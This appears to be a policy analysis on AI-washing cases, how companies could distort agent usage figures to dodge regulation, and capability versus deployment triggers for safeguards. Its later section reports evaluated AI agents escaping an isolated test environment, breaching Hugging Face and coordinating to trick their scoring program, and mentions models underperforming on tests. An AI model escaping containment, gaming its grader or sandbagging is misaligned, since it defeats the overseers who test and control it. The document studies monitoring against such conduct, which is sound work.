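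These buyers would distort other figures too. Each licence would count as a deal signed, and the man's test agent would count as an agent created. He could also have truthfully said in a survey that he was piloting an agent.

The FTC alleged that Air AI and its owners took roughly $19 million from customers. The proposed settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants couldn't pay. The $50,000 they must pay is less than 0.3% of what they allegedly took. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) reports that Presto paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The long prison sentence in the PGI Global case followed the theft of more than $57 million, so other companies can probably learn little from it about the penalties for exaggerating automation.

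The number of enforcement cases also depends on what the person counting includes. DLA Piper called Air AI the FTC's fourth AI-washing case of 2025, in late August, while Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) puts the total for that year at more than a dozen. Legal 500 found no SEC cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026. But in May the SEC charged a Texan, Nathan Fuller, over trading bots that lacked the AI he had described to investors, a case covered in Financial Express' *Who is Nathan Fuller?*

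Regulators relied on specific claims in these cases, such as a completion rate or a list of abilities. The claim that a product is an "agent" is much harder to disprove, because the seller can point to a loose definition that the product meets. The clinic's reminder software could probably keep its current name unless the seller also claimed that the software made its own decisions.

### Reasons to report less

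All of these companies gained by exaggerating what their software did. The incentive reverses once a high figure brings legal duties or bad publicity. Suppose a regulator requires an outside audit of any company whose agents take more than a million irreversible actions a month without human approval. A company whose agents take 1.6 million could avoid the audit in several ways without changing what its agents do.

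The company could adopt a narrow definition of an agent that excludes any system following a written workflow, and report only 900,000 actions. It could split the work between two subsidiaries that report 800,000 each. Or it could relabel its agents as "workflow automation" and report none. This is agent-washing in reverse, and one company might do both by marketing a product as an agent while reporting it to the regulator as ordinary software.

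Companies can also overstate or understate automation through how they define human involvement. Presto left its workers abroad out of the figures to make its system look more automated. A company trying to avoid an audit could hire similar workers just to click "approve" and count every click as human approval.

Some companies would under-report without intending to deceive. Gartner warns that when companies block or heavily restrict agents, employees may turn to unapproved tools, so managers know less about what is in use. A company that banned agents might therefore sincerely report having none while its staff ran dozens.

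Companies that publish figures voluntarily have the easier option of stopping. Much of the best evidence on agents, including Anthropic's data on tool calls and approvals, is available because a company chose to release it. If regulators began to impose duties based on those figures, companies might publish less detail next time, or nothing at all.

### Which remedy stops which distortion

Some remedies work against both exaggeration and concealment, but each leaves gaps.

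| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Relabelling, flattering units and splitting between subsidiaries | Invented numbers, and products designed to fall just outside the definition |
| Audits of a sample from the company's own list | Agents that don't exist, and people secretly doing the work | Agents missing from the list |
| Matching against billing or network records | Totals far from actual use, and unlisted agents that use outside providers | Agents on private hardware, and pointless activity that someone really paid for |
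| Penalties | Some deliberate false statements | Vague labels, and sellers who can't pay |

A common definition would have to cover how tasks and actions are counted, as well as what an agent is. To rule out rates like Presto's, it would have to count a task as automated only if no person helped, regardless of who employs that person. To keep owners from splitting actions among their companies, it would have to add up the actions of all companies under one owner. Companies could still adjust their products to fit the wording, for example by adding one fixed step so that an agent qualifies as a workflow.

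Audits work well against exaggeration because the auditor can pick entries at random and check each one. If a share *f* of the entries is false, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of entries are false, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If 1% are false, a sample of 299 is needed for the same chance. For the first version of Presto's own technology, a single order would have been enough if the auditor had traced it to the worker who typed it in.

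The same audit can't find an agent that the company left off the list, however large the sample. To catch under-reporting, the auditor has to start from records that the company didn't choose and check whether each one appears in its report. For example, a bank could supply a random sample of the company's outgoing transfers, and the auditor could ask who or what started each one.

Billing records can test the totals more quickly. Suppose a company claims 10,000 active agents but pays its model provider $200 a month. That is two cents per agent, which buys about 140,000 tokens at OpenRouter's recent average price. The less efficient of the two dentist agents used 75,000 tokens to move one appointment, so each of the company's agents could do about two such jobs a month.

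Matching would expose claims like Presto's only if the auditor also checked payments for labour, since the contractors' invoices would show the work that the software wasn't doing. It wouldn't remove the tokens that employees waste to climb a leaderboard, because the provider bills for them. It also wouldn't help much against self-payments on x402, which leave genuine records. Placeholder entries in agent registers are easier to catch, because most would have no bills or traffic to match.

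Penalties depend on the other remedies, because a regulator has to detect a false figure before punishing it. If a company gains *G* from a false figure and has a probability *p* of getting caught, a fine has to exceed *G*/*p* to make the lie unprofitable on average. For a company that gains $19 million and has an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $38 million. Fines of that size can't deter a small seller that has already spent the money, but they could deter a large technology company.

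Where reporting is voluntary, heavier fines for false figures would also give companies more reason not to report. A regulator that wants to use these figures would therefore have to make reporting compulsory and penalise a missing report at least as heavily as a false one.

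## Deployment indicators and capability evaluations as triggers for action

A trigger is a level of an indicator or test result that sets off an agreed response, such as an audit or a pause in training. Setting triggers lets regulators decide part of their response in advance. AI companies have mostly tied their triggers to capability evaluations, while some European laws also use the number of users.

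### The case for testing ability

The argument for capability triggers has three premises: an agent can't cause a harm that is beyond its abilities, developers can test for dangerous abilities before release, and safeguards take so long to build that the work has to start before release. If all three hold, a test result is a good signal because it arrives before anyone can use the model to do harm.

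The first premise is almost self-evident for deliberate attacks but less helpful for accidents. An agent needs only the ordinary ability to run a command to delete a live database by mistake, and a more capable agent might have noticed the error. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would miss such accidents.

Developers have given reasons to doubt the second premise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the model. OpenAI also plans for the possibility that models will deliberately underperform in tests. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Testing can also be dangerous, since an agent with a harmful ability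 may use that ability during the test.

Someone who rejects the third premise can accept that safeguards take time but deny that they have to come first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens, and that a company can withdraw a model it offers through an API. Waiting for small-scale misuse and then withdrawing the model is reasonable for ordinary scams, but it doesn't work for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, or for a harm that is catastrophic the first time. OpenAI accepts that past deployments provide important information about existing risks, but says that safeguards may be needed before a new kind of severe harm has ever occurred.

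### The case for watching use

Supporters of deployment triggers point out that harm requires access and use as well as capability. Even a highly capable model can't empty a bank account if nobody has connected it to the bank. They also argue that capability evaluations miss how people delegate tasks to agents, and that duties imposed before anyone uses a product can be wasted.

However, very little use may be enough to cause harm, as with a lone criminal. The first premise therefore supports a trigger based on volume of use only for harms that grow with that volume.

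A test doesn't have to reproduce how people usually delegate to a model if it assumes the worst case. OpenAI tries to approximate the most an adversary could get out of a model by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software. This largely answers the second premise for misuse, but not for accidents. For example, testing Claude alone would never have shown that 86% of paid testers would let a dangerous command through.

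The third premise is weakest when the possible harm is severe, because early duties then work like insurance and can be worthwhile even if the harm never occurs. How much protection is justified depends on the resources it requires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That would be excessive for a model that can barely fill in a form, but it seems reasonable for one that can break into companies' computer systems. A regulator therefore needs some idea of a model's capabilities even to judge whether a duty is premature.

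### Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require.

OpenAI still works roughly this way. It tracks model capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it creates a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

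In *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, 25 days before the designation, OpenAI had decided that Astra might be Critical and begun requiring monitoring whenever it used tools. Acting on suspicion was sensible, because waiting for certainty would have delayed this safeguard while the model was already running.

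Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Most concern what a model can do, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. But one applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The same model could cross this threshold at a company that lets it help train its successors but not at one that uses it to answer emails.

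Both companies therefore take deployment into account, but mostly without numbers.

| Company | Condition that involves deployment | Consequence | Level that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People rely heavily on AI systems with extensive access | Developers should argue that the systems won't commit catastrophic sabotage | Not quantified |
| Anthropic | An internal model does large-scale, fully autonomous research | Anthropic includes it in its next risk report if earlier reports covered only much lower risks | Not quantified |
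| OpenAI | Large-scale internal deployment of a model that is High for cybersecurity | OpenAI needs safeguards against the model acting on its own | Not quantified |
| OpenAI | A significant change in how people can use an existing model | OpenAI reassesses the model | Not quantified |
| OpenAI | Training or evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model | OpenAI monitors the run | Every run |

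Neither framework ties a safeguard to a measured level of tokens, tool calls or unreviewed actions. "Large-scale" could mean a hundred agents or a million, and the company decides which. Outsiders could more easily tell whether a company had crossed a numerical threshold, although the company could also choose to stay just below it.

The effect of a threshold also depends on the response attached to it. Anthropic recommends safety standards for the whole industry at each threshold, but says it can't commit to following them on its own. It does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It also promises to delay a model that could automate AI research until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

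### Counting users in law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Other criteria include the number of registered end-users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to.

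The threshold of 10,000 registered business users is easy to check but only loosely related to the number of agents in use. A bank that runs 100,000 agents counts as one business user, as does a florist who registered but no longer uses the model. Companies that reach the model through a service such as OpenRouter might not appear among the developer's registered users. Passing the threshold also doesn't automatically make a model a systemic risk, because reach is only one of the criteria the Commission considers.

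Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, sets a threshold based on actual use. It puts stricter duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Platforms have to publish their numbers at least every six months. If a platform falls below 45 million, the stricter duties still apply until it has stayed below that number for a full year.

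The way users are counted has led to lawsuits. The clothing retailer Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users, but argued that the law counted only those who saw content from the outside sellers on its site. It estimated from those sellers' share of sales that about 30 million had. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected the argument. Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen the outside sellers' content, so the Commission could presume that all of them had.

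A week later, Meta and TikTok won a case over the supervision fees that large platforms pay, which depend partly on their user numbers. The court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. It left the fees in place for up to a year so the Commission could correct the error.

A regulator could apply the Zalando rule to agents. If a company's logs don't distinguish its agents' actions from its employees', the regulator would presume that agents took all of them. This would give companies a reason to keep good records, which would help reduce under-reporting. But the rule works only if there is a count of total actions, and there may be none for agents on private hardware.

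Agents also make it harder to count a platform's users. The Digital Services Act lets platforms exclude bots from the count if they can do so without extra tracking. If someone's shopping agent visits Zalando every day but the person never does, it is unclear whether that person counts as a user.

### An incident before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved. Some of them spent days coordinating attempts to trick the program that scored their test.

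The breach involved an unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so no public adoption figure could have warned of it. Ability, access and weak oversight came together inside one company, which made the risk live without any deployment in the usual sense.

The same eight measures might do better inside a laboratory, where the company can see everything its agents do.

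| Measure | What it could have shown inside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Token and tool-call volume | Heavy use, which is normal in a large evaluation |
| Web traffic | Connections to the outside from a test meant to be isolated |
| Payments | Nothing, unless the agents bought something |
| Registered identities | Whose agents they were, probably after the breach |
| Connected tools | The access OpenAI had granted, but not what the agents gained by escaping |
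| Length of work | Long stretches without human input, which an evaluation may require |
| Automation share | Close to 100%, as in any automated test |
| Human review per action | Few human checks, both before and during the incident |

Most of these numbers would have looked normal because an evaluation is supposed to run many agents without help. Two of the measures could have been useful if modified.

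In an isolated test, a single outside connection should trigger action, whatever the agents' share of web traffic. Web traffic would have worked as an alarm if OpenAI had looked for such a connection.

Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and didn't monitor every run that used tools. Tracking the share of tool-using runs with working monitoring would have exposed that gap in time to close it. This measure wouldn't have predicted this particular attack, but a low share for highly capable agents would have been reason enough to act.

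The list of tools connected to an agent is normally an upper limit on what it can reach. But an agent that can break into other systems can extend its reach, so the list could be misleading. Capability evaluations are therefore needed to know whether a list of permissions actually limits what the agent can reach.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have been plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what behaviour it had to catch, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be.

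An incident in September was a fairer test of the monitoring system. A model in training found a way onto the live internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, reported by the company that runs the system.

### How early a trigger has to be

A monthly count would have been far too slow for an attack that took hours, but it may be fast enough for risks that grow with use over months, if the trigger is set low enough.

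Suppose a regulator wants to prevent use from reaching some level *L*, and the response takes *r* months from the trigger to working safeguards. If use doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*r*/*d*) in that time. The trigger *T* therefore has to be:

*T* = *L* / 2^(*r*/*d*)

If agent use doubles every four months and safeguards take 12 months to put in place, use will double three times before the safeguards work. The trigger therefore has to be set at one eighth of the level the regulator wants to avoid. For example, to have safeguards working before agents take eight million unreviewed irreversible actions a month, the regulator has to start responding when they take one million.

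The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If a regulator expects use to double every four months but it doubles every three, use will grow 16-fold during the response and reach twice the intended limit. A deployment overhang, if there is one, could cause this kind of surprise.

Delays in the data count as part of the response time. If the figures arrive two months late, *r* becomes 14 and the trigger has to fall from about 13% of the limit to 9%. The Digital Services Act's timetable would be too slow for growth at this speed. A platform that passed 45 million users just after publishing its figures might not publish again for six months, and its new duties start only four months after the Commission designates it. If its number of users doubled every four months, it could have about 255 million when those duties began.

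A fast response helps more than a precise indicator. The table assumes that use doubles every four months.

| Response | Time it takes | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of two weeks to improve safeguards | Half a month | 92% of the limit |
| New monitoring system | 3 months | 59% |
| New company-wide controls | 12 months | 13% |
| New law | 24 months | 2% |

The times are only illustrative, except for OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in the summer. Stopping agents can be much quicker than making them safe. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI can now halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. But after the September incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

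Capability triggers need a margin for the same reason. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold scaling buffer, intended to ensure that tests would detect warning signs well before a model became dangerous. If the scale of training doubled every six months, that buffer would last about 15 months. But Anthropic found that its techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence, and relied on observation and rough estimates. To avoid rushed testing, it also lengthened the interval between evaluations in 2024 from three months to six, during which a quantity that doubles every four months would grow 2.8-fold.

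The formula also assumes smooth growth. A large software company could switch off approval prompts for a million customers at once, and use would pass both the trigger and the limit on the same day. A regulator would need advance notice of changes like that. OpenAI has a similar internal rule, which requires a reassessment for any significant change in how people can use a model.

### False alarms and missed alarms

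A trigger set at one eighth of the limit will often raise a false alarm, because many products grow quickly at first and then stall before reaching the limit. If a regulator raises too many false alarms, the companies that need to respond will stop paying attention.

Requiring both a capability result and a deployment figure before acting would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous services. Suppose 50 of 1,050 agent services will become dangerous without safeguards. A capability test flags 90% of the dangerous services and 30% of the others. A deployment indicator flags 80% of the dangerous services and 20% of the others. If their errors are independent, the possible rules perform as follows.

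| Rule | Dangerous services flagged | Dangerous services missed | Harmless services flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 45 | 5 | 300 |
| Deployment alone | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| Both required | 36 | 14 | 60 |
| Either is enough | 49 | 1 | 440 |

Requiring both capability and deployment, rather than capability alone, avoids 240 false alarms but misses nine more dangerous services. It is the better rule only if a missed alarm is less than about 27 times as bad as a false one (240 divided by nine). That is probably true for an agent that sometimes books the wrong hotel, but clearly not for one that could help someone start a pandemic.

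I think this is the main reason not to use one rule for every risk. If a model could carry out a single catastrophic act, that capability should be enough to require full safeguards, however few people use the model. For errors that accumulate with use, waiting for deployment data can avoid a lot of unnecessary work.

It is also optimistic to assume that the errors are independent. A company that runs its own tests and reports its own usage could report lower numbers for both to avoid regulation. The joint rule would then miss more than 14 of the 50.

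### Capability first, then scale

Preparation can start with a capability result, and deployment can then determine how much protection to put in place. This gets most of the benefit of a joint rule without waiting for both signals.

OpenAI's monitoring rule from August already combines the two signals. Capability determines which models it covers, and tool use determines which runs. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra might be Critical, it extended the rule to everything Astra did with tools. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides OpenAI's safeguards by stage, with containment during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale after release. Anthropic's threshold for heavily relied-on systems also combines the two signals. The company expects the required safety argument to be fairly simple when the risk is only plausible and to become more demanding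 as the risk gets harder to rule out.

For agents that make payments, a rule of this kind might have three steps.

| What has happened | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Tests show that agents can complete bank transfers reliably | Builds logs and a way to stop the agents, and measures how many bad transfers its reviewers catch |
| Customers connect the agents to real accounts | Monitors every transfer an agent starts |
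| Unapproved transfers reach the trigger level | Brings in outside auditors and limits further growth until they are satisfied |

Preparing early also makes the last trigger more accurate. Suppose the full response takes 12 months, but nine months of that work starts after the capability result and is done by the time use reaches the trigger. Only three months of work remain, so the trigger can be set at 59% of the limit instead of 13%, and fewer products will set it off and then stall before reaching the limit.

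The limit has to come from a model of the risk. Stein offers a starting point by listing five changes that make agents' tools riskier: moves from reading to acting, from constrained to open environments, from low to high stakes, from small to wide use, and from human to AI authorship. Stein also notes that some regulators already track how far critical organisations depend on a few language models. This work shows regulators which trends to worry about, but not the level at which the risk becomes too high.

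For accidents, simple arithmetic can supply a level. If agents take *N* irreversible actions a month, a share *q* of them would cause serious harm, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the harmful ones, the expected number of serious accidents is:

*N* × *q* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose one action in 100,000 would cause serious harm, and a regulator will tolerate five serious accidents a month. If reviewers catch 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's automatic classifier did in its experiment, the limit is about 4.5 million actions a month. If they catch 13.6%, as the human testers did, the limit is about 580,000. If the company has prepared early, the trigger would be about 2.7 million actions in the first case and 340,000 in the second. A company could therefore run more agents by getting better at catching their mistakes, which gives it a better incentive than a fixed cap on tokens or users would.

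This way of setting a limit doesn't work for correlated failure, where a separate limit on how many actions depend on one model or one reviewer would make more sense. It also doesn't work against attackers, who deliberately choose the most harmful actions.

Even for ordinary accidents, the harmful share *q* is a guess. To estimate it, someone would have to divide the number of serious accidents by the number of irreversible actions that could have caused them, ideally separately for payments, deletions and messages. Companies that run agents have much of the data needed to count the actions, but they learn about accidents mainly when customers complain. An agreed way to report accidents may therefore be needed before anyone can choose a defensible trigger.
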